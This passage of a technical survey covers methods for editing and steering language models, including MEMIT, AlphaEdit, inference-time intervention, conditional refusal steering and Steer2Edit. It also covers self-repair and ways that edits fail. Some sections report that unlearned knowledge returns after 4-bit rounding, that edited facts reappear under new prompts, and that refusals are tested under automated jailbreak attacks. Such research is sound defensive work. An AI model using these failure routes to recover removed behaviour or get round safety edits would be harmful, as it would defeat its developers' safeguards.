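When the training data were entirely harmful, they projected every matrix. The resulting Llama-2 model scored almost the same as the model before fine-tuning, 1.055 against 1.058 for harmfulness and 6.34 against 6.31 for general usefulness. Projecting everything may therefore have done little more than cancel the training, which is good only when nothing in the training is worth keeping. In the summary experiment, projecting seven random matrices would have been a useful control to test whether the similarity score finds the right ones.

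### Trimming a task vector

V in Safe LoRA is a task vector, the difference between fine-tuned and original weights. To remove a behavior, an editor can train a copy of the model to show that behavior, then subtract the resulting task vector from the original model. Much of the vector may be unrelated to the behavior, so it helps to trim the vector before subtracting it.

Two methods for merging fine-tuned models trim task vectors differently. TIES-Merging (Yadav et al., 2023) ranks weight changes by magnitude across the whole vector, keeps a chosen top percentage and sets the rest to zero. Model Breadcrumbs (Davari and Belilovsky) ranks them within each layer and removes both the smallest changes and a few of the largest, which it treats as outliers.

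Suppose fine-tuning changed four weights in layer A by 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and four in layer B by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Keeping the largest half of all eight changes leaves 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in layer A but only 0.3 in layer B. Removing the smallest half and the largest quarter within each layer leaves 0.5 in layer A and 0.2 in layer B. Comparing the two methods would therefore not separate the effect of ranking globally from the effect of dropping the largest changes.

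The rescaling problem affects task vectors as well as weight magnitudes, because rescaling a matrix also rescales its part of the task vector. Fine-tuning with Adam may reduce the problem in practice, because Adam adjusts its steps so that weights with very different gradients move by similar amounts.

### Spreading a factual edit over several layers

Factual editing changes a model's answer, for instance so that it places a landmark in a different city. The usual methods treat the second MLP matrix of a layer as a memory. Its input, called a key, encodes the subject of a question, and its output, called a value, adds information about that subject to the residual stream. ROME, an early method, writes a new association into this matrix in a single layer.

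*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the change δ to the residual stream after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of δ, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies all that is left. If each step succeeds, every layer contributes a sixth of δ. The rule therefore gives layers equal shares of the effect on the residual stream rather than of the number of weights.

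Meng and colleagues spread the edit because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes are more robust. The saving is easy to calculate. The smallest change to W that adds δ to its output for key k is δkᵀ/‖k‖², which has norm ‖δ‖/‖k‖. If n layers each supply δ/n and their keys have equal length, the squared norm of the whole edit is

$$n\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{n\lVert k\rVert}\right)^2=\frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert k\rVert^2}.$$

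Splitting an edit evenly across six layers with keys of equal length takes a sixth of the total squared norm that editing one layer would take. If the keys differ in length, the total is smallest when each layer's share is proportional to ‖k‖², so a layer with keys twice as long should contribute four times as much. Both results ignore the effect of an edit on later layers. Concentrating an edit in the layer that responds most can be worse than spreading it, even if the layers don't interact, because the squared norm grows with the square of each layer's contribution.

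After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 73.7% of the time with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME, down from 83.5% before editing. But ROME made its edits one at a time, while MEMIT made them all at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made MEMIT's edits one at a time too. ROME still forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT, though MEMIT's individual edits succeeded less often.

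Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME requires the edited matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the error. This looser objective could account for part of MEMIT's better memory.

### Directions that stored facts hardly use

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so a strong edit can still disturb the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) confines each edit to directions that existing facts hardly use. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of the facts to preserve, usually 100,000 from Wikipedia. An update Δ changes the outputs for those keys by ΔK₀. AlphaEdit replaces Δ with ΔP, where P projects onto the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues are at most 0.01. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all the keys along its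 eigenvector, so it is near zero when the keys have almost no component in that direction.

The cutoff has the same role as the preservation threshold in weight deletion. If every eigenvalue below it were exactly zero, no preserved output of the matrix would change. Because they are only small, the guarantee is approximate:

$$\lVert \Delta P K_0\rVert_F^2 \le 0.01\,\lVert \Delta P\rVert_F^2 .$$

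The number of directions open to editing in a layer is the number of its eigenvalues at or below 0.01, so it can differ from layer to layer. It also depends on the scale of the keys. If a layer's eigenvalues are 50, 0.02 and 0.004, only one direction is open to editing. If the keys were half as long, the eigenvalues would be 12.5, 0.005 and 0.001, and two directions would be open. Doubling the weights that read those keys would compensate for the change and leave the model's behavior the same, so the extra direction doesn't reflect any real difference in the knowledge stored in the model. Setting the cutoff as a fraction of the sum of each layer's eigenvalues would avoid this dependence on scale.

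AlphaEdit edits the same layers as the method it modifies, usually MEMIT, so the eigenvalue cutoff determines only which directions change within those layers. The table compares AlphaEdit and MEMIT after 2,000 sequential edits. It gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the new answer, in the original wording and in paraphrases, and the percentage of related questions on which it kept the correct answer.

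| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases | Related facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J, original | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |

The projection helped a great deal in Llama, but the edited model still lost more than 20 points on related facts. A fact about a similar subject may have a key close to the edited fact's key, and the guarantee covers only the facts in K₀.

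Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these results at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, the success rate was 48% to 49% in all four models they tested. They suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions. But GPT-J's rate had recovered to 97.8% by 10,000 edits, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They leave open whether the recovery is real. General ability also declined, with Llama-3-8B's score on a reading test falling from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

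The edited models also produced incoherent text, which the scores above don't measure because they only compare the probabilities of two answers. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused the incoherence. AlphaEdit failed outright on Gemma-2-2B, possibly because that model normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which changes the size of the edit's contribution.

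### Finding the best layer to edit

MEMIT edits layers chosen by causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name in a question, restores the original activations at one place in the network, and records how much of the right answer's probability returns. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers that causal tracing identifies are the best ones to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could recall and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers.

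The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing result for the fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects there. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from poor results at the last layer, so avoiding that layer may matter more than finding the ideal one.

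Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to removing a behavior. Tracing was no more useful for this, and across all the goals and editing methods they tried, it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others.

Some scores may still be useful for choosing layers. Tracing measures where information passes through the network, while a first-order score estimates the effect of the edit. The methods in this study also write something new into a layer, which they can do almost anywhere in the network. Setting weights to zero can only remove what those weights already contribute, so location should matter more for deletion.

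Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) asked in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* whether each fact needs to be edited at its own layer. They edited three models at every layer, using five sets of facts, and compared the best single layer for a whole set with the best layer for each fact. In 6 of the 15 comparisons, the success rates did not differ significantly, and in most of the others the gap was small. The largest gaps, about seven points, were on long biographical texts. The best layers were similar across sets of facts but different in each model. An editor can therefore test layers on a small sample once per model instead of repeating the search for every edit.

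To avoid even that search, they propose scoring each layer L by

$$\sum_i \nabla_L\,\ell(\text{old answer}_i)\cdot\nabla_L\,\ell(\text{new answer}_i)$$

and editing the layer with the highest total. The score is large where the old and new answers both have steep gradients that point in similar directions. It found good layers at least 30 times faster than trying them all. On GPT-2 XL, overall editing scores were on average 1.9% higher than with causal tracing. But like SalUn's gradients, the score changes when a layer's weights are rescaled, so it isn't strictly comparable between layers.

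Edits at the chosen layer succeeded more often than edits at random layers, but they did not consistently have fewer side effects. In Gemma3-12B, edits at the chosen layer succeeded 95.4% of the time, against an average of 82.0% for three random layers. The model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same 77.4% of the time, slightly less than the 79.9% for the random layers. GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern, with 95.4% of unrelated answers unchanged against 97.0% for random layers. In LLaMA2-7B, the chosen layer was marginally better on both measures.

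## Thresholds in activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. An editor adds a vector to the residual stream, or to the outputs of some attention heads, each time the model processes a token. The editor chooses which layers or heads to steer, how strongly, and on which inputs, and any of these choices can involve a threshold.

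The usual steering vector is a difference of averages. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes an early version that subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, such as "Hate" from "Love". Later versions average over many examples of each kind. If m_l⁺ is the average activation in layer l on examples of the wanted behavior, and m_l⁻ the average on examples of the unwanted one, then

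$$v_l = m_l^+ - m_l^-,\qquad h_l' = h_l+\alpha v_l ,$$

where h_l is the activation and α is the strength.

### When steering is a weight edit

Some kinds of steering are weight edits in another form. Suppose a matrix W with a bias b (a constant vector added to its output) computes Wz + b. Steering that output gives

$$Wz+b+\alpha v = Wz+(b+\alpha v),$$

so adding the same vector on every token is exactly a change of bias. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used this identity to release a permanently edited Llama 2 model. As with projection edits, the norm of the change is a better measure of budget than the number of changed weights, because steering one layer of a model with a 4,096-number stream changes 4,096 biases however weak the steering is.

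Changing W alone can't add the same vector for every input. Adding vkᵀ to W adds (k · z)v to the output, which always points along v but varies in size with the input z. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves that such changes to a head's value or output matrix shift the residual stream in one fixed direction. Similar changes to the query or key matrices, which determine which tokens a head attends to, shift it in directions that depend on the context.

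Steering can also project a direction d out of the stream. This projection is linear, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows how to fold it into a matrix that writes to the stream, which gives the projection edit from the previous section. Because the stream is a sum, projecting d out of it at every point is equivalent to editing every matrix that writes to it, including the embedding. *WAQS* (2026) folds into the weights a broader class of steering rules, in which the size and direction of the shift both depend on the input.

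Steering the input of an MLP is only approximately a weight edit. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for small changes. Adding Δh to the input h has the same first-order effect as adding a ΔW to each matrix W that multiplies h, where ΔW h = WΔh. But steering the input has no equivalent to changing the MLP's last matrix, which steering after the MLP can reproduce. The match also gets worse as the changes grow, and a ΔW that works for one h generally fails for another.

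### Why a single strength is not neutral

In most transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that if L layers add independent vectors of length 1, the expected squared norm is L, so the norm is about √L. A later layer then needs an output of about that size to overwrite the stream, which encourages still larger outputs. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyzed. One exception is the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which rescales its stream to prevent this growth.

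Suppose the stream has norm 20 at layer 5 and 80 at layer 25, and its component along the unwanted direction has length 3 at layer 5 and 16 at layer 25. The table compares three ways to set the strength.

| Rule | Change at layer 5 | Change at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector of length 10 | 10 (50% of the norm) | 10 (12.5%) |
| Add a vector of 20% of the norm | 4 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Project the direction out | 3 (15%) | 16 (20%) |

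The fixed vector has length 10, so it is a four times larger relative change at layer 5, where the stream has length 20, than at layer 25, where the stream has length 80. Relative size matters because each attention or MLP block normalizes the stream before using it. If the added vector is at a right angle to the stream, it makes up 10/√(20² + 10²) = 0.45 of the normalized stream's length at layer 5 and 0.12 at layer 25. Normalization also shrinks the rest of the stream by 11% at layer 5 but by less than 1% at layer 25, so the early edit is more likely to cause side effects.

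Setting the strength relative to the norm removes this imbalance, but it assumes that equal relative changes do equal good and harm in every layer. That is as arbitrary as deleting an equal share of each layer's weights. Projection needs no strength setting because it removes whatever component the activation has along the direction. It leaves an input with no such component unchanged, while an added vector shifts every input by the same amount.

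The same α can distribute the change across layers differently depending on whether the steering vectors are normalized. A steering vector computed as a difference of average activations has its own length in each layer, and may be longer where the residual stream is longer. If both lengths grow fourfold from an early layer to a late one, the same α produces the same relative change in each layer. If the editor first scales every vector to length 1, the same α produces a larger relative change in early layers, as in the first row of the table.

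Steering more layers also increases the total steering strength, because the added vectors accumulate in the residual stream. Adding a vector of length 2 in the same direction at ten layers can leave a component of length 20. A comparison between steering five layers and ten therefore has to adjust α. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) uses the number of layers to control strength. Its method scales attention keys instead of adding a vector. The effect of the scaling factor leveled off almost immediately, while steering more layers changed the model's internal state smoothly.

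In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that, in the two cases they tested, steering did little when its strength matched the change in activations that occurs naturally when a model performs the task. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. Replacing the activation at a single layer with the natural one achieved less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at all the remaining layers too. An editor who steers one layer may therefore need a strength far outside the model's normal range.

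### Ranking heads by what a probe can read

Li and colleagues developed Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which steers individual attention heads to make a model's answers more truthful. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For each of these 1,024 heads, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output, with examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They then ranked all the heads by probe accuracy on held-out examples and steered the top 48.

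A global threshold selects heads by how accurately a linear classifier can separate true from false answers using each head's output. This accuracy is comparable across heads because multiplying a head's output by ten doesn't change it. The best head, in layer 14, had an accuracy of 83.3%. Each selected head receives the shift ασθ, where θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. A single α therefore shifts every selected head by the same number of its own standard deviations, which was 15 in the main experiments.

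Li and colleagues compared this selection with two others, each at its best strength. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. KL divergence measures how much the steered model's predictions on ordinary text differ from the original's.

| Places steered | α | True × informative (%) | True (%) | KL divergence |
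|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 0.08 |
| Heads with the best probes | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |
| Single coordinates from one joint probe | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 1.95 |

Steering the selected heads improved the main score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.9 for steering all heads, but it also changed ordinary predictions more than three times as much. The two edits are similar in size when measured by the sum of squared shifts. If the selection again had 48 heads, this sum is 48 × 20² = 19,200 squared standard deviations, compared with 1,024 × 5² = 25,600 for all heads. Selecting heads therefore seems to have increased both the benefit and the disturbance relative to the size of the edit.

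The method in the last row also ranks coordinates globally, by the size of their coefficients in a single probe trained on all heads together. These coefficients depend on each coordinate's scale, since a coordinate with smaller values needs a larger coefficient to have the same influence. This could explain some of the disturbance. The comparison omits the obvious layerwise rule of steering the best one or two heads in every layer.

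ITI carried over to other tests without an obvious loss of knowledge. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. The main side effect was that stronger steering led the model to answer "I have no comment" more often.

An accurate probe shows that a head's output contains information about truth, not that the head causes the model to answer truthfully. In the ITI study, probe accuracy was about 40 points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers, so the model often failed to use information that a probe could read. Steering these heads can change the answers, but steering other heads with less accurate probes might work as well or better.

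A small experiment that a researcher posted to an online forum in August 2026 found a clearer separation between where a model's sycophancy is easiest to detect and where removing parts of the model reduces it. Probes detected sycophancy best at layer 21, but a search for parts whose removal reduced it selected nine attention heads in layers 10 to 16 and three groups of MLP neurons. Steering the layers with the best probes would therefore have missed those heads. Removing all twelve parts lowered sycophancy from 97% to 78%, while a control score fell by three points.

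### A threshold on inputs

Conditional activation steering (CAST) uses a threshold to decide when to steer. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They compute one vector that makes the model refuse and another, the condition vector c, that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. At one chosen layer, the program compares the prompt's activation h with its projection onto c:

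$$\operatorname{sim}(h,\operatorname{proj}_c h)=\frac{|c\cdot h|}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

If the similarity is on the chosen side of a cutoff θ, the program adds the refusal vector at its own set of layers for every token of the answer. Lee and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function to the projection. A search over the training prompts selects the layer to check, the cutoff and the side that best separate the two kinds of prompt. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the program checks layer 7 and steers when the similarity is below 0.048.

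The norm of the residual stream cancels in this formula, so its growth with depth doesn't affect the similarity. The threshold still has to be set separately for each model and layer. Workable thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition in another model, Zephyr. Layers also differ in which side of the threshold indicates harm.

The condition prevented most refusals of harmless prompts. On average over the seven models, steering every prompt raised refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 93%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 2% to 85%. With the condition, the models refused 84% of harmful prompts and 4% of harmless ones. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so these results don't show how CAST treats harmless questions on sensitive subjects, like the questions about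 money that edited models refused in Orgad and colleagues' study.

Other methods apply a condition to each token or coordinate. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steers against toxicity only on tokens where an internal feature associated with toxicity is above 0.1. *GAPS* (2026) steers each coordinate of the activation only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted behavior. Such conditions can reduce side effects without changing which layers the editor steers.

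### Scoring layers before steering them

Several recent methods choose layers without testing every one. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measures how closely 500 difference vectors at each layer point in the same direction, using their average pairwise cosine. Steering more often worked well at layers with high agreement. Cosine doesn't depend on vector length, so norm growth can't bias the score toward late layers.

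*TopoSteer* (2026) also scores layers by the geometry of these differences, after standardizing them, and steers the K best. Each of these layers receives its own unscaled vector with one shared α, so the scores determine which layers are steered and the vectors' lengths determine their relative strengths. In *Steering by Influence* (2026), scores that estimate the influence of training examples were highest in the middle layers, but the method steers every layer except the first and last at the same strength. The paper proposes using the scores to set each layer's strength and predicts that this would cause less damage, but leaves testing it to future work.

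A good choice of layers may also depend on the input. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) predicts how much it would help to steer each layer alone on a given input, then chooses how many of the highest-scoring layers to steer. Scores for single layers can miss effects that appear only when several layers change together, as happened when Orgad and colleagues deleted weights in separate ranges of layers.

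### From a steering vector to a divided budget

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use steering vectors in *Steer2Edit* to decide which parts of a model to edit and by how much. For each layer, they compute one difference of averages, v, from the attention output and another from the MLP output. They can edit the output matrix of each attention head and the output weights of each MLP neuron.

Each component W receives the change

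$$\Delta W=\lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top,\qquad \hat k=\frac{W^\top \hat v}{\lVert W^\top\hat v\rVert},$$

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The vector k̂ makes the edit respond to the same inputs that already lead the component to write along v. Substituting it gives

$$W+\Delta W=\left(I+\frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^\top\hat v\rVert}\,\hat v\hat v^\top\right)W .$$

A positive λ strengthens what the component writes along v, and a negative one weakens it. Setting λ = −‖Wᵀv̂‖ gives exactly a projection edit. Steer2Edit can therefore amplify, dampen or remove the same direction in different components, while ordinary steering adds it everywhere.

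The score g of a component is the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. It is positive if the component usually pushes toward the wanted behavior and negative if it pushes away. Sun and colleagues choose the strengths by maximizing total alignment minus a penalty on the size of the edit:

$$\sum_i g_i\lambda_i-\rho\left(a\sum_i|\lambda_i|+\frac{1-a}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i^2\right).$$

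Here ρ sets the overall penalty, and a, between 0 and 1, controls how many components the edit leaves untouched. Since v̂ and k̂ have length 1, |λ_i| is the Frobenius norm of the change to component i, so the last sum is the squared norm of the whole edit. Each component can be solved separately, which gives

$$\lambda_i=\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i|-\rho a,\,0)}{\rho(1-a)} .$$

This is a soft threshold. A component stays unchanged if |g| is below ρa and changes only slightly if |g| is just above it. With ρ = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the cutoff is 0.16, and scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.36 and −0.26 give strengths of 0, 1, 5 and −2.5.

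The cutoff is the same at every depth, but attention heads and MLP neurons have separate values of ρ. If ρ is 0.45 for the neurons in this example, a neuron needs a score above 0.36, while a head needs only a score above 0.16. Each head is therefore compared with all the heads in the network, and each neuron with all the neurons. The editor decides how to balance the two groups.

The edits for refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully mostly involved a few attention heads, while those for shortening a model's reasoning involved many MLP neurons across many layers. Steering a single layer barely shortened reasoning. Because the rule doesn't fix each layer's share in advance, these patterns are some evidence about where each behavior can be changed, unlike the equal shares in the sycophancy study. But a cosine ignores the size of a component's output, so a component with a small output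 in the right direction can outrank one that contributes much more.

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with ITI and AUSteer, which was introduced in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* and steers single coordinates. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat refused harmful requests under two automated attacks and its average accuracy on three general tests.

| Method | Refusals under attack (%) | General accuracy (%) |
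|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| ITI, balanced setting | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| ITI, strongest setting | 81.8 | 9.0 |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| AUSteer, strongest setting | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |

Steer2Edit also did better than adding vectors to every layer with one shared strength. At a strength of 0.5, this uniform steering raised refusals under attack to 60.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts that looked suspicious from 60.1% to 65.8%. Steer2Edit refused a similar share of those harmless prompts, 66.4%, with far more refusals under attack. At equal performance on other tasks, its average advantage over the best steering method was 17.2% for refusals, 9.8% for truthfulness and 12.2% for shorter reasoning.

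The side effects could still be large. In Llama 2 70B, refusals under attack rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but general accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. Uniform steering raised refusals to at most 79.4%, with an accuracy of 37.9%.

These comparisons don't isolate the threshold. Sun and colleagues point out that each method selects its own components, so the advantage could come from the selection or from the form of the edit. Their tests of variants are more informative. Replacing the soft cutoff with a hard one, while editing the same number of components, lowered the average product of behavior score and general accuracy from 0.427 to 0.271. Editing every component lowered it to 0.076. However, the hard cutoff did slightly better in one of the two reasoning models.

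Replacing the cosine with a raw dot product lowered the average to 0.039. One model's reasoning shrank to 21 tokens, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to layers with large activations, which dominate a global ranking of raw scores. This explanation is plausible, but λ grows with the score, so if they kept the same ρ, the change also altered the total size of the edit. None of the variants gives each layer its own cutoff, so whether a global threshold on cosines is better than a layerwise one is an open question.

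### Seventeen heads and one direction

The forum experiment also compared editing selected heads with removing a single direction. The researcher started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. To repair it, the researcher ran the original model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected parts into the fine-tuned one. The candidates were 784 attention heads and 224 groups of MLP neurons from all layers.

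The search first kept the 200 candidate heads that fine-tuning had changed most, then tested each alone on multiple-choice medical questions. It added the best ones in turn, keeping each only if the answers improved and a science score stayed above a limit. It finished with 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. A language model then judged the responses to 36 new medical questions without being shown which method had produced each one.

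| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The difference between 27 and 10 safe answers is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 95% intervals are roughly 59% to 86% for the heads and 16% to 44% for the direction. But the comparison covers one model, one kind of fine-tuning and one random seed, and an automatic judge rated the answers.

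The two interventions also differ in many ways besides how they divide the edit. Copying 17 heads replaces about 2,200 numbers per token with values that the original model computed for the same prompt. Removing a direction applies the same rule to every prompt and needs no second model at run time. The heads came from a search that tested their effect on behavior, while the direction came from a difference of averages. To separate some of these factors, one could remove a direction from the outputs of those 17 heads alone, or copy 17 heads chosen layer by layer.

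A control with 17 random heads and neuron groups improved the multiple-choice score by 1.5, compared with 8.0 for the chosen heads, which supports the selection. How much fine-tuning had changed a part's weights poorly predicted the part's effect (rank correlation −0.17), so a threshold on weight change would have selected the wrong parts.

Like CAST's cutoffs, the limit on the science score needed adjusting for each model. When the researcher repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B with the limit used for Qwen, the search rejected nearly every candidate and the advice hardly improved. With a looser limit, the search selected 14 parts, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama.

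## Whether the removal lasts

The 17 heads that repaired the medical model all lay within eight layers. An edit that concentrated may leave other ways of producing the behavior intact, and later layers may compensate for what the edited ones no longer do. A more spread-out edit may be easier for rounding or brief training to reverse, because each weight changes less. If an edit of norm B changes m weights by equal amounts, each weight moves by B/√m, so spreading the edit over 32 layers instead of one makes each change about 5.7 times smaller. This concern applies to edits that shift many weights slightly, not to deletion, because a deleted weight changes by its full size whichever layer it is in.

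An edit may also block the use of knowledge without removing it. If it blocks only one path from the stored knowledge to the answer, a new prompt may elicit the answer through another. Even if no prompt does, the knowledge may remain in the weights, where a little training can make it usable again.

### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled the attention part of one layer at a time in a language model with 7 billion weights, replacing the part's output with its output on other prompts. As the model completed 1,209 factual sentences, they measured the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the word that the intact model favored. Often a later attention part raised that word's logit more than it had before. Late MLP parts, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together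 made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. The model's developers had not trained it with parts randomly switched off, which could have taught it to compensate like this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a word's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly between words and sometimes exceeded what the head had directly added. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, and the model divides by the stream's length before producing its output, so whatever remains in the stream has a larger effect.

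Some apparent repair happens without any backup component taking over. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer's output partly reverses the output of the layer before it, even in unedited models. The correction also scales with the size of the output it corrects. If a layer adds 10 to some quantity and the next layer always subtracts 30% of that, removing the first contribution lowers the total by only 7, although nothing has replaced it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly attributes part of the apparent repair to opposition already present in the intact model.

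Corrections of this kind don't necessarily mislead an editor, because a first-order score uses a gradient that passes through the later layers and so already counts the contribution as 7. True backups are a bigger problem. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the two effects separately in GPT-2 XL. When ten heads were removed, increased contributions from other parts supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. When twenty or more were removed, these contributions supplied at least twice as much as the weakened opposition did.

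Such backups are hard to find using scores from an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2 small, where three heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name into a sentence and eight others are known backups. In the intact model, a backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. When heads were scored by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed, this rose to 94%. A global or layerwise threshold applied once to the intact model's scores would therefore probably miss many of these backups.

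These experiments show that other routes exist, which is one possible reason Orgad and colleagues' deletions worked only over a broad range of layers. They don't compare a concentrated removal with an equally large one spread over more layers, so they can't show that the number of layers matters. Self-repair also happens immediately, so any test of the edited model already includes its effect. It weakens the edit from the start, but makes it wear off sooner only if later training strengthens the backups.

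### Old answers under new prompts

An edit can pass the usual tests and still fail when the prompt changes. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then put text that mentioned the old answer before the question. They call an edit superficial if the old answer comes back. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the old answer came back for each of three kinds of added text. Without the added text, all three editing methods had succeeded 100% of the time.

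| Method | Old answer described | Old answer repeated | Question naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| MEMIT | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |

Xie and colleagues built the test from facts for which they had already seen such a reversal, so these rates are useful for comparing methods but don't apply to edits in general. ROME edits one layer and MEMIT edits several, but MEMIT was clearly better with only one of the three kinds of text. AlphaEdit normally edits the same layers as MEMIT, but did much worse with two of the three. So neither the number nor the choice of layers can explain the pattern. The form or size of the change inside those layers is a likelier cause.

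After edits with ROME and MEMIT, the old answer reappeared through attention heads in layers well after the MLP matrices that these methods edit. Disabling the most relevant heads lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% after ROME and from 56.9% to 37.4% after MEMIT, but raised the new answer's probability by only 4.2 and 2.7 percentage points. In a smaller Llama model that had undergone unlearning, removing the most relevant tenth of the directions in the output matrices of such heads lowered the probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54.0% to 29.0%.

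The edit may have failed to block the use of old knowledge because it left a later route to that knowledge intact, or the heads may be copying the old answer from the added text. The sycophancy studies showed that models also adopt wrong answers that a user suggests. Adding text about a third answer that was never correct would help to separate stored knowledge from copying.

### How rounding can undo an edit

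Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to a small number of levels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization can restore knowledge a model had unlearned. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

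The table shows several methods for making a model forget the Harry Potter novels. The score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the book. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the text less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as an example of a bad answer.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
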